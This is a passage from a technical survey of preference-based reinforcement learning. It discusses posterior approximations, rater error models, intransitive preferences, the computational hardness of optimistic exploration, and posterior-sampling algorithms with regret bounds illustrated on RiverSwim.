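| Cruising | 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Changing lanes | −1 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Braking hard | −1 | −0.07 | −1 | −0.24 |

The estimated reward for changing lanes is now positive, and nearly all of the penalty falls on the hard stop. The learner needed a pair of drives that differed only in this respect, so credit assignment depends on exploration. Posterior sampling encourages such tests because the posterior represents the ambiguity. After the first label, the reward for changing lanes had a standard deviation of 0.46, so it was still positive in 44% of draws.

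Novoseller and colleagues also use Gaussian processes, which let the learner apply what it infers about one state and action to similar ones. If the passenger dislikes braking hard at 50 km/h, the learner also lowers its estimate for braking hard at 55 km/h, even if it has never tried that.

### Approximating the posterior

The linear model can produce impossible probabilities. After the first label in the example, 46% of the posterior draws imply that the first drive would win with a probability below 0 or above 1. The logistic link prevents this, but the posterior then has no simple formula.

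With a normal prior and normal noise, the logarithm of each factor in the posterior is a quadratic function of the rewards. Sums of quadratics are quadratic, so the posterior stays normal no matter how many labels arrive. With a logistic link, each comparison instead adds −log(1 + e^(−z)) to the log posterior. These terms don't combine into anything simpler, and normalizing the posterior requires an integral over all the unknown rewards.

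The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its highest point. The learner finds this point by solving a convex problem, which is easy, and sets the width from the curvature there. The inverse of the covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1} + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(x_i^1 - x_i^2)(x_i^1 - x_i^2)^\top,$$

so lopsided comparisons narrow the distribution very little. Novoseller and colleagues also multiply the covariance by a constant that they tune to control how much the learner explores.

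The exact posterior is often lopsided too, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. Suppose the gap between two trajectories has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the first trajectory wins all five comparisons. The Laplace approximation has mean 2.13 and standard deviation 1.17. It gives a 3.5% chance that the first trajectory is worse, whereas the exact posterior gives 1.1%. For a gap above 5, the approximation gives 0.7% and the exact posterior 3.1%. A learner using the approximation would therefore retest the loser too often and underestimate how much better the winner might be.

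Bootstrapping does not assume a normal distribution. The learner draws a random sample of its past comparisons, with replacement, fits the rewards to that sample and acts on the result. But if the first trajectory has won all five comparisons, every sample contains five wins, so the fits are identical and none allows for the loser being better. Phan and colleagues showed, for numerical rewards, that an error of this kind can make regret grow steadily.

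With neural networks, the learner can use an ensemble, as with numerical rewards, and pick one of its models at random for each episode. If each model starts from its own random draw from the prior and is penalized for moving away from that draw, the models' predictions can differ even when the labels are consistent. The spread of these predictions still depends on the designer's choices, so it may be too narrow or too wide.

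### Errors by the rater

The link function treats every mistake as a fresh accident. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, separate two sources of error. Their rater has a private version ϑ of the true reward coefficients θ, and prefers the first trajectory with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\vartheta \cdot (\phi(\tau^1) - \phi(\tau^2))}}, \qquad \vartheta \sim N(\theta,\, I/\lambda^2),$$

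where φ(τ) lists the trajectory's features, such as its visit counts. Deliberateness, β, measures how consistently the rater follows their own scores. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the trajectory they score higher. Knowledge, λ, measures how close those scores are to the truth. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the regression formula.)

More labels can make up for low deliberateness. If the true gap is 1 and a knowledgeable rater has β = 0.2, the rater picks the better trajectory only 55% of the time, but the majority of 400 labels is right about 98% of the time.

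A rater with low knowledge, by contrast, repeats the same mistake. Suppose the first of the two drives with a difference of (2, −1, −1) is better by 1. With λ = 2, each of the rater's coefficients is off by about 0.5, and the gap they perceive has a standard deviation of 1.22 around the true gap. About 21% of such raters have the order wrong, and asking them again doesn't correct the error. Asking other raters helps if their errors are independent.

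A more deliberate rater reliably picks the better trajectory but reveals little about how much better it is, because a higher β multiplies every gap and makes choices across large gaps even more lopsided. With β = 2, a gap of 5 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 10 with β = 1, so it is just as uninformative.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Sometimes no list of rewards fits the labels, even when the raters are careful. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C with at least the higher of those two frequencies.

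A group of raters can violate this even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one ranks three trajectories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If a random rater judges each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Each result implies a gap of 0.69 in favour of the winner, but the gaps around a cycle have to add up to zero.

The learner's conclusion then depends on which pairs it has compared. If it compares all three pairs equally often, it becomes more and more certain that A, B and C are equally good. If it compares only A with B and B with C, it infers that A beats C 80% of the time, although the true figure is 33%. A narrow posterior doesn't mean the conclusion is correct, because the posterior describes uncertainty only among models that are all wrong.

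Regret also loses its meaning, since there is no reward to measure it by. Zhang and colleagues list several kinds of winner that researchers have studied as replacements for the best option. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, a Copeland winner beats the most others, and a Borda winner has the highest average chance of winning. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any option. The cycle has no Condorcet winner, but choosing each trajectory with probability one third gives a von Neumann winner.

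These definitions can disagree even without a cycle. If A beats each of B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time, then A is the Condorcet winner but B is the Borda winner. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would also rank B first, because B wins the most comparisons.

Preferences can also follow a consistent score that isn't a sum over steps. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reaction depends on a hidden internal state, such as growing frustration with a text. The same sentence may please a reader on the first page and annoy them on the tenth. A learner that assumes each step has a fixed reward will give the sentence some average value and may use it badly in both cases.

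One remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, so that each step's reward can depend on everything before it. But the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length. In RiverSwim, 12 state–action pairs over 20 steps give up to 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, sequences. Kausik and colleagues obtain better guarantees by modelling the internal state explicitly and allowing feedback during the episode. Their example is a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit if all the earlier digits are also correct. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but someone who hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries.

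A learner that passes the comparisons directly to an algorithm designed for numerical feedback provably fails to make its regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. A different reduction to numerical feedback works, but it requires changes inside the algorithm and applies to a class of optimistic methods.

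## Optimism with trajectory comparisons and the difficulty of computing it

An optimistic learner with numerical rewards chooses one policy per episode, and it can often find that policy by dynamic programming with a bonus at each step. When it learns from comparisons instead, it has to choose two policies, and it is uncertain about the difference between whole trajectories. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for this setting, but dynamic programming can't solve the search problem in their algorithm.

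Each trajectory τ has a list φ(τ) of d known features, such as visit counts, and its score is assumed to be φ(τ)·w, where w is an unknown list of coefficients. Preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores. If φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that policy π produces, the policy's value is φ(π)·w. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner knows the transitions and can compute φ(π) for any policy.

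### The Dueling RL algorithm

The learner repeats five steps in each round:

1. Estimate w by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the past labels most probable, with a small penalty on large coefficients. If the estimate ŵ is longer than a known limit W, move it back within the limit.
2. Build an ellipsoid around ŵ that contains the true w with high probability:

$$(w - \hat w)^\top V (w - \hat w) \le (2\kappa\beta)^2, \qquad V = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

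Here x_i is the difference in features between the two trajectories in comparison i, λ sets the size of the penalty, and β grows roughly as √d.

3. Keep every policy π that no rival clearly beats. A policy stays if, for every rival π′,

$$(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi'))\cdot \hat w + \gamma\,\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\| \ge 0, \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{x^\top \bar V^{-1} x}.$$

The matrix V̄ is like V but uses the policies' average features instead of the trajectories' features. The multiplier γ is 2κβ plus a term that accounts for the difference between the two matrices.

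4. Among the remaining policies, choose the pair with the largest ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖.
5. Run both policies, ask for a label and add it to the data.

The norm ‖x‖ measures how uncertain the learner is about a gap between two policies. It is large when the trajectories in past comparisons differed little in the features where the two policies differ.

Step 3 is the optimistic part, because the learner keeps every policy that could plausibly match each rival. In step 4, the learner looks for information. The method isn't optimism in the strict sense, because the learner doesn't act on the single most favourable model.

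For example, suppose there are two features and the estimated weights are ŵ = (1, 0.2), with uncertainties of about 0.1 in the first coefficient and about 0.5 in the second. Policies A, B, C and D have average features (3, 0), (2, 1), (2.5, −1) and (0, 0), so their estimated values are 3, 2.2, 2.3 and 0. With γ = 2, a policy is kept if its estimated value is lower than each other policy's by no more than twice the uncertainty in the difference between them.

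| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Is the worse policy ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.51 | No |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.50 | No |
| B and C | 0.1 | 1.00 | No |

The learner compares B with C, although A has the highest estimated value. B and C differ most in the second feature, whose coefficient is the uncertain one, and one comparison between them roughly halves that coefficient's variance.

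The proof relies on the best policy surviving step 3. The learner chooses the pair of surviving policies it is most uncertain about, so it is at least as uncertain about the gap between those two as about the gap between the best policy and either of them. The round's regret, averaged over the two policies, is therefore at most 2γ times the uncertainty about the pair, so both policies are nearly optimal when that uncertainty is small.

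The difference in features that limits the regret also enlarges V̄, which reduces later uncertainty. This avoids the problem that Novoseller and colleagues found with the usual counting argument, where each policy's own features count towards the regret but only the difference between the two policies' features adds to the data.

### The regret bounds

For known transitions, the theorem gives a regret bound of order (κ + BW)d√T, ignoring logarithms, where B ≥ 1 is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature list. The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. The abstract gives the bound as SHd√T, but S is probably the limit on the length of w, which the appendix also calls S. A remark after the theorem has √κ in place of κ, but the theorem's formula doesn't support this because it multiplies κ by β, which is always at least 1.

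The multiplier γ is also much larger in theory than in the example. For two coefficients, 10,000 rounds, a 5% chance of failure and B = W = 1, γ is about 200. The learner would then need about 9,900 comparisons to rule out the worse of two policies, even if it compared only those two and their gap were as large as B and W allow.

When the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates φ(π) from the observed transition frequencies. It adds a bonus for each state–action pair that it has rarely tried, both when it rules out policies and when it chooses the pair to compare. The regret bound becomes

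$$\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH} + HS\sqrt{AdTH},$$

where S is now the number of states. The version in the abstract, (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH), omits κ and has lower powers of some of the other quantities.

In RiverSwim, with visit counts as features, S = 6, A = 2, H = 20 and d = 12. The abstract's expression is then about 1,400√T, and the last two terms of the theorem are about 7,400√T. With κ = 485 million, the theorem's first term is about 5.8 billion times √T. The average regret of the two policies can't exceed 20 per round, so the theorem's bound improves on this trivial limit only after about 8 × 10¹⁶ rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues quote only the first term, κd√T, which leaves out the regret from learning the transitions.

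*Dueling RL* reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how the method would do on a problem small enough to search exhaustively.

### More general models and feedback

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) extend optimism to general classes of models, where rewards and transitions needn't be linear in known features. Their algorithm fits the transitions by value-targeted regression, which scores a model by how well it predicts the value of the next state instead of the next state itself. It then chooses exploratory policies by solving an optimistic planning problem. They prove a lower bound showing that the algorithm is nearly optimal in the linear case, and also cover comparisons among n trajectories at once.

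For linear problems, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give the algorithm's regret as d√(HT), without κ. κ is absent because the analysis assumes a linear link function, whose slope is the same everywhere. In Wu and Sun's example, total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the probability of winning is (1 + gap)/2, where the gap is the difference in total reward, so κ is only 2. The better bound therefore depends on assuming that lopsided comparisons stay informative, and it doesn't apply to Bradley–Terry labels.

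Kausik and colleagues model a person's hidden internal state and give two optimistic algorithms for numerical feedback. Under their assumptions, the part of the regret due to the transitions grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

Kausik and colleagues then adapt such algorithms to comparisons through a reduction that bounds the regret of both policies being compared. If each new policy were instead compared with a fixed reference policy, and the result treated as a numerical score, a reference worse than the best policy by 1 would add 1 to the regret in every round, however good the new policies became. The reduction doesn't by itself make the optimistic search any faster.

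### Why dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming finds the best action in each state regardless of how the learner got there, which works when the score is a sum over steps. But the uncertainty bonus is the norm of a sum of features, so the best action can depend on how the learner reached the state, even with two steps and one feature.

Suppose each of two steps offers an action with feature +1 and another with feature −1, and the bonus is |x₁ + x₂|. The best second action is the one that matches the first, which gives a bonus of 2 instead of 0. It can't be determined until the first action is known, so the backward calculation can't begin. With a sampled weight θ = 0.7, by contrast, the score is 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂, and +1 is best at each step regardless of the action chosen at the other.

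Improving a policy one action at a time can also fail. If the second action has feature −1.5 instead of −1, choosing it at both steps gives a bonus of 3. A search that starts from +1 at both steps has a bonus of 2, and changing either action alone lowers it to 0.5, so the search stops at 2.

The learner could record the running total of features as part of the state. In RiverSwim this would mean tracking 12 visit counts, which can have up to 85 million combinations of values at the end of a 20-step episode. It would also optimize the wrong quantity when transitions are random, because the algorithm's bonus depends on the policy's average features. Suppose a coin toss sets x₁ to +1 or −1. A policy that copies the coin at the second step ends with a total of +2 or −2, so its average and bonus are both 0. A policy that always chooses +1 at the second step has an average and bonus of 1. Planning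 with running totals would pick the first policy, because both of its possible totals are 2 away from zero.

Replacing the norm with a sum of step bonuses would make planning easy, but the bonus might never shrink. Suppose one trajectory contains a step of type A and a step of type B, and the learner compares it 10,000 times with a trajectory that contains neither. With κλ = 1, the uncertainty about the total reward for A and B falls to 0.01. But the learner can't separate the two rewards using these labels, so its uncertainty about each stays at 0.71, and the step bonuses add up to 1.41. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reduce this. With a numerical reward at each step, both bonuses would shrink, which is why UCBVI can use step bonuses.

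In the example with one feature, the learner only has to plan twice, once for θ = 1 and once for θ = −1, and keep the better policy, because |x| is the larger of x and −x. With d features, the norm is the largest value of θ·x over an ellipsoid of directions θ, and the number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with d. Even trying every combination of signs would take 4,096 planning problems for 12 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. A randomised method draws one direction and solves one planning problem for it.

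### What has been proved about the difficulty

The difficulty already exists when a learner runs one policy and receives a numerical score for the whole trajectory. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study this case with known transitions. Their optimistic learner chooses the policy that maximises

$$d_\pi \cdot \hat r + \ell\,\|d_\pi\|,$$

where d_π lists the policy's expected visit counts, r̂ is the estimated reward list and ℓ sets the size of the bonus. They call this step computationally intractable because it requires maximising a convex function.

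The optimistic learner has a proven regret bound of SAH√K over K episodes, and a learner that uses Thompson sampling has one of (SA)^(3/2)H√K. In RiverSwim, the Thompson sampling bound is 3.5 times as large, so that learner needs 12 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. But it needs only a few thousand basic operations per episode, while an exhaustive optimistic search would cover 2¹²⁰ policies.

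Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say that maximising the bonus for comparisons is intractable even with a modest number of states and known transitions. They cite Efroni and colleagues and a 2017 result by Atamtürk and Gómez that this kind of convex maximisation is NP-hard in general. As with the NP-hardness of optimism in linear bandits, hardness over general regions doesn't automatically imply hardness over a special one, such as the set of visit counts that policies can produce. Their appendix doesn't prove hardness for that set separately.

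A short argument fills this gap when the matrix in the norm can be arbitrary. Suppose the first transition sends the learner to one of n states with equal probability. In each state it chooses an action with feature +1 or −1, and each state has its own coordinate in the feature vector. For any network linking some of the states, there is a matrix for which the squared bonus rises by the same amount for every linked pair with opposite signs. Maximising the bonus then means dividing the states into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the NP-hard max-cut problem.

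Choosing two policies is no easier in this example, because the most uncertain pair consists of the policy with the largest bonus and the policy that reverses all its actions. But the matrix in a real run comes from the learner's own comparisons, and the argument doesn't show that the computation is hard for such matrices.

NP-hardness also concerns exact solutions in the worst case. An approximate search would be enough for step 4 of *Dueling RL*, since choosing a pair with at least half the maximum uncertainty would only double the regret bound. The learner would still have to restrict the search to the policies that survived step 3.

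Wu and Sun say it is "unclear how to implement" the search for the most uncertain pair, because standard planning methods don't apply, and equally unclear how to keep track of a set of surviving policies that can be exponentially large. These claims are weaker than a hardness theorem because they describe only the lack of a known method.

They also say that searching the models consistent with trajectory-level data takes time at least exponential in the length of the episode. They don't prove this, but they attribute the difficulty to credit assignment. The data constrain only combinations of rewards, so the learner can't simply put a confidence interval around each reward as UCRL2 does.

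### Ways to avoid the search

Optimism remains practical when there are few options. In simulations, the optimistic algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2026) chose among 30 options, which gives only 435 different pairs to check. Optimism is harder to compute in a decision process because each policy is an option, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the numbers of states and steps.

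Another solution is to use optimism only where it is easy to compute. When the transitions are unknown, Efroni and colleagues' learner samples the rewards and adds an optimistic bonus for the transitions. It observes every transition, so this bonus is a sum over steps and ordinary planning works. The regret bound is S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. This result is for numerical scores, but the transition bonuses in *Dueling RL* are also sums over steps, so there too the computational difficulty comes from uncertainty about the rewards.

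Wang, Liu and Jin proposed a more general approach in 2023, a reduction that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons. According to Wu and Sun, the reduction compares new policies with a fixed one, and its computing time depends on that algorithm.

Comparing trajectories against a fixed comparator lets us convert preference labels into estimates of reward differences. If a trajectory wins 73% of its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model implies that its total reward is about 1 higher than the comparator's. With 400 labels, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. If the true gap is 5, the standard error rises to about 0.6, because the trajectory wins almost every comparison. The reduction's guarantee covers only the policy it outputs, so it suits a learner that aims for low simple regret. It doesn't ensure that both of the policies compared during learning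 are good.

Methods based on optimal design choose comparisons for the information they provide. Zhan, Uehara, Sun and Lee developed one in 2023 whose guarantee scales better with d than the reduction's, but it relies on the same search over pairs of policies as *Dueling RL*. The table applies rates that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collected to an example with 6 states, 2 actions, 12 coefficients, κ = 150 and ε = 0.1. The rates describe how many comparisons are needed to find a policy within ε of the best. They leave out constants and logarithms, so only large differences matter.

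| Method | Comparisons needed | Example | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction | κ²d³/ε² | 3.9 billion | An ordinary learning algorithm |
| Zhan and colleagues' optimal design | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 320 million | Search over pairs of policies |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' randomised method | κd³/ε² | 26 million | An ordinary learning algorithm |

The randomised method's bound is the smallest in this example because it contains κ instead of κ². The optimal-design method's bound has a lower power of d, so that method would need fewer comparisons if κ were small and d were large.

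Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also use optimal design in a way that avoids the search over policies. Their learner first collects a batch of trajectory pairs without asking for labels, then chooses which pairs to show the person. It repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of V, which measures how much information the data contain about all the coefficients together. Adding a pair with difference x multiplies the determinant by 1 + ‖x‖², with V in place of V̄ in the norm, so this rule also picks the most uncertain pair. With the uncertainties in the earlier example, comparing B with C would double the determinant, while comparing A with B would raise it by 26%.

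This greedy choice only requires checking a finite list, and it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of the design objective. The learner may ask about the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given, which often takes fewer labels. But in the worst case, any method with regret of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

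Selecting from recorded pairs can't help if the batch contains nothing informative, as when every trajectory in RiverSwim stays near the left bank. The learner still needs to choose policies that reach new states. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose such policies by sampling reward coefficients at random.

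## Posterior sampling with trajectory comparisons

A learner that samples its reward coefficients can use ordinary planning, because the sampled coefficients assign a reward to every step. It still needs a second trajectory for the person to compare with the first, and its regret bound has to hold even though the labels give information only about the difference in reward between the two trajectories.

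### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Dueling Posterior Sampling, by Novoseller and colleagues, was the first preference-based method with a regret guarantee. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two models independently from the posterior, each with its own transitions and rewards.
2. Compute the best policy for each model by dynamic programming.
3. Run each policy for one episode and ask which trajectory is better.
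4. Update the transition counts and the regression that assigns credit to individual steps.

The theorem assumes a linear link function, so a trajectory wins a comparison with probability 1/2 plus the gap in total reward. The designer therefore has to scale the rewards so that no gap exceeds 1/2. Bayesian regret grows at the asymptotic rate S√(2AT log A), where T is the number of individual steps.

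The proof begins by showing that the sampled policies converge to the best one. If the learner stopped trying an action in some state, the reward for that action would stay uncertain, so the learner would eventually draw a value high enough to make the action worth trying again.

The next step bounds the regret of one policy when its opponent comes from a fixed distribution. The information ratio is then at most SA/2 in the long run. There are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies, so the entropy of the best one is at most SH log A. Over N rounds, with T = NH steps for this policy, the earlier formula for the information ratio gives

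$$\sqrt{\frac{SA}{2}\cdot SH\log A\cdot N} = S\sqrt{\frac{AT\log A}{2}}.$$

Doubling this for the two policies gives the stated rate. The last step of the proof allows the opponent's distribution to change, provided it converges.

In RiverSwim, the regret rate is about 10√T. A round has 40 steps and adds at most 1 to the regret in the scaled units, so the formula improves on the trivial bound of 1 per round after about 4,000 rounds. Novoseller and colleagues' theorem is asymptotic because the transition estimates take time to converge, so it doesn't guarantee that the formula applies that early. If the learner knew the transitions, the bound on the information ratio would hold from the first round.

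Strictly, the information-ratio argument also requires that, given the data, the sampled policy has the same distribution as the best policy. But the algorithm draws rewards from a widened normal distribution, which isn't the exact posterior for binary labels.

### Gaussian noise and a worst-case bound

Wu and Sun prove a worst-case bound for PR-LSVI, an algorithm that uses randomised exploration instead of a prior. The bound applies to linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Tabular problems are a special case with d = SA.

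The learner fits the reward coefficients by maximum likelihood and adds normal noise to them. The noise is largest in directions where past pairs of trajectories differed little, so it reflects the uncertainty that remains given the labels. The learner then works backwards through the episode, estimating the value of the next state by regression and adding noise there too. Where data are scarce, this noise could produce values that are far too high, so the learner replaces the estimate with the maximum reward possible over the remaining steps.

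The learner follows the resulting policy and compares its trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. Reusing that policy simplifies the regret calculation because each policy appears once as the new policy and once as the comparator, so the total is about twice the regret from the new policies alone.

Using the previous policy as the comparator also helps the proof, which has to show that the learner is optimistic often enough. The learner is optimistic when the sampled gap between the new policy and the comparator is at least as large as the true gap between the best policy and the comparator. In the related proof by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, this happens with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%, whenever the confidence ellipsoid contains the true coefficients. The argument requires a comparator that doesn't depend on the current noise, such as the previous policy.

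The regret bound, ignoring logarithms, is

$$\epsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2},$$

where B limits the length of the coefficient list and ε is a threshold for requesting labels. With Bradley–Terry labels, a finite number of actions and ε of order 1/√T, the algorithm has both regret of order √T and polynomial running time. Wu and Sun say that no earlier method for preferences had achieved sublinear worst-case regret efficiently, even in tabular problems.

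They call the result near-optimal, but this refers only to its growth with T, and they acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. In 20-step RiverSwim, the last term of the bound alone is about 2 × 10²⁹. Since no round can add more than 40 to the regret, the bound becomes informative only after about 6 × 10²⁷ rounds. The optimistic bound of Pacchiano and colleagues became informative after 8 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

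### Asking only when sampled rewards disagree

PR-LSVI runs two policies in every round but doesn't always ask for a label. It considers pairs of reward lists, θ and θ′, drawn from its sampling distribution, and requests a label only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left|(\phi(\tau^1)-\phi(\tau^2))\cdot(\theta-\theta')\right| > \epsilon.$$

The learner can estimate the left side by drawing many such pairs. If the gap between the trajectories has standard deviation s under this distribution, two draws of the gap differ by 1.13s on average.

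This rule measures uncertainty about the size of the gap, so the learner may request a label even when it can already predict the answer. Suppose it estimates the gap at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The winner is then predictable, but two draws differ by 0.56 on average. With ε = 0.1, this difference exceeds the threshold, so the learner requests a label that provides little information.

The algorithm allows for such labels by making the noise wide enough for the worst case. With κ = 150, d = 12, ε = 0.1 and a pair whose feature difference has length 1, it would query that same pair roughly 230,000 times before stopping, even if the two trajectories were equally good and every label was as informative as possible.

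The number of labels is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/ε². If ε = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of labels as T^(2β), ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, β = 1/2 gives regret of order 1,000 and about a million labels, while β = 1/4 gives regret of order 32,000 and about 1,000 labels.

No algorithm can improve on this tradeoff in the worst case. Sekhari, Sridharan, Sun and Wu proved in 2023 that any algorithm with expected regret of order T^(1−β) needs on the order of T^(2β) labels on some problem. Their result is for contextual dueling bandits, a special case of learning from trajectories in which each episode is a single choice.

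A rough calculation explains the exponents. With n labels, a learner can't reliably tell which of two options is better if their rewards differ by less than about 1/√n. If it settles on the wrong one, it loses about T/√n over T rounds, which is again about 32,000 for a million rounds and 1,000 labels.

### Thompson sampling for general models

Wu and Sun's other algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), does use a prior. The learner draws one transition model and one reward function from the posterior, plans a policy for them, and again compares it with the previous policy. The reward function needn't be linear in known features.

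The analysis shows how posterior sampling can work with differences alone. Let r* be the true reward function and r_t the sampled one, and suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the transitions. The expected regret of the new policy π_t is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V^{\pi_t}_{r_t}-V^{\pi_{t-1}}_{r_t}\right)-\left(V^{\pi_t}_{r^*}-V^{\pi_{t-1}}_{r^*}\right)\right].$$

As in the factor-of-two theorem, the best value is the same on average under r_t and r*. The learner chose π_{t−1} before drawing r_t, so the value of π_{t−1} is also the same on average under both, and subtracting it from the best value preserves the equality. This leaves only the error in the difference in value between two policies that the learner compares.

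The Bayesian regret bound is of order

$$\epsilon T + H^2 E_P\sqrt{T\iota_P} + \kappa E_R\sqrt{T\iota_R}.$$

Terms with subscript P concern transitions, and those with subscript R concern differences in reward between trajectories. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one can surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. ι measures the size of the model class as the logarithm of the number of narrow bands of functions needed to cover it. For rewards with d linear coefficients, both E_R and ι_R are about d, so the last term is about κd^(3/2)√T.

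The rate is better when rewards are linear, transitions are known, and the learner asks for every label. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' confidence ellipsoid has a radius of about √(κd), and the uncertainties about the compared gaps add up to about √(dT). Substituting these into Wu and Sun's decomposition gives Bayesian regret of order √κ·d√T. With a correct prior, posterior sampling therefore avoids the extra √d, as it does with numerical rewards.

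The main computational difficulty is sampling from the posterior, and Wu and Sun suggest using bootstrapping for this. PbTS works unchanged when a trajectory's score isn't a sum over its steps, but in that case there is no known efficient way to plan, even with a modest number of states.

### Sampling with any planner

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues drop the assumption of linear transitions. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), samples reward coefficients from a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate. It can then pass them to any reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for a given reward. The comparator is again the previous policy.

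The worst-case regret bound is of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows as d^(3/2) in the number of features d, compared with d³ for Wu and Sun's bound. With 12 features, this makes the factor in d about 42 times smaller.

However, Wu and Sun's bound includes the regret from learning the transitions, whereas the bound from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues includes only the regret of the two policies compared in each round, not the episodes that the planner uses for training.

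RPO requires each policy's value to be within 1/√T of the best possible under its sampled reward. Finding such a policy by trial and error generally takes on the order of T episodes. If the planner started from scratch in each round, 10,000 rounds would take on the order of 100 million practice episodes, and more for large problems. Reusing data about the transitions would reduce this number, but the guarantee would still suit a simulator better than a setting where every episode affects someone.

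A version for simple regret centres the noise on zero instead of on the estimate. The learner then explores whatever the labels have left uncertain, whether or not it looks good, so regret during learning can grow in proportion to T. At the end, the learner averages its reward estimates from all rounds and computes a policy that maximises the averaged reward. This policy's value is within about √(κd³/T) of the best.

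In the batched version, which selects pairs for labelling by optimal design, a batch ends once its pairs would raise the determinant of the information matrix by a factor of 1 + C. With C = 1, the regret bound rises by only 41%, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of T. For 12 features, trajectory features of length at most 20 and a regularisation constant of 2, 10,000 rounds need at most about 210 batches. Several people can label a batch at the same time, since choosing the next pair doesn't require the answer to the previous one.

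### Sampling value functions

In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) sample an action-value function instead of a full model. This function, f_h(s, a), gives the total reward from taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. Planning then only requires picking the action with the highest value in each state. The learner recovers each step's reward by subtracting the expected value of the next state from f_h(s, a), then uses these rewards to calculate how well the function fits the labels.

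The stated regret bound is of order κH√(dT log N), where N is the size of the function class and d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which measures the variety of mismatches between a function's value at one step and its value at the next. The analysis assumes that the sampled function and the true one have the same distribution given the data, so the bound holds on average over the prior.

The class must also contain every mixture of functions that a posterior could produce, and it must remain closed under the backward calculation. Linear classes satisfy both conditions. For a finite class, T labels can arrive in 2^T sequences, each with its own posterior, so log N can grow in proportion to T. The whole bound then becomes proportional to T. Feng and Fu acknowledge this problem and suggest rounding the functions to a fixed precision.

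The paper assumes that the learner knows the transitions, and remarks that estimates would work equally well because their error shrinks as 1/√t in every state. The error shrinks this way only if the learner keeps visiting every state. In RiverSwim, a learner that stays near the left bank learns nothing about the current upstream. The paper also gives κ = 2 for the logistic link, but the slope of that curve is never above 1/4, so κ is at least 4.

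The lemma that bounds the errors at individual steps has a more serious problem. It applies a result for labels that depend on the value at a single step, but the actual labels depend on sums over whole trajectories. Suppose two functions are identical except that one is higher by 1 for every state and action at the first step. This raises both trajectories' totals equally, so the labels have the same distribution under both functions. The squared difference between the functions at that step adds up to T over T rounds, but the lemma bounds it by roughly log T. The regret rate may still be correct, but this proof doesn't establish it.

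### Starting from an offline dataset

Agnihotri and colleagues aim for low simple regret. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), forms its prior from an offline dataset of N labelled pairs, runs K online rounds, and then outputs the best policy for the most probable model.

The PSPL paper describes its algorithm as a top-two method. In the original Top-Two Thompson Sampling, the learner redraws its second model until that model's best option differs from the first model's. PSPL does not redraw, so it chooses pairs the same way Dueling Posterior Sampling does.

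For a fixed N, the stated bound on simple regret is of order √(S²AH³/K). The full bound is also proportional to √δ₂, where δ₂ is meant to limit the probability that the offline data suggest a wrong policy:

$$\delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2} + e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}.$$

In this formula, γ is a bound on the rater's error rate.

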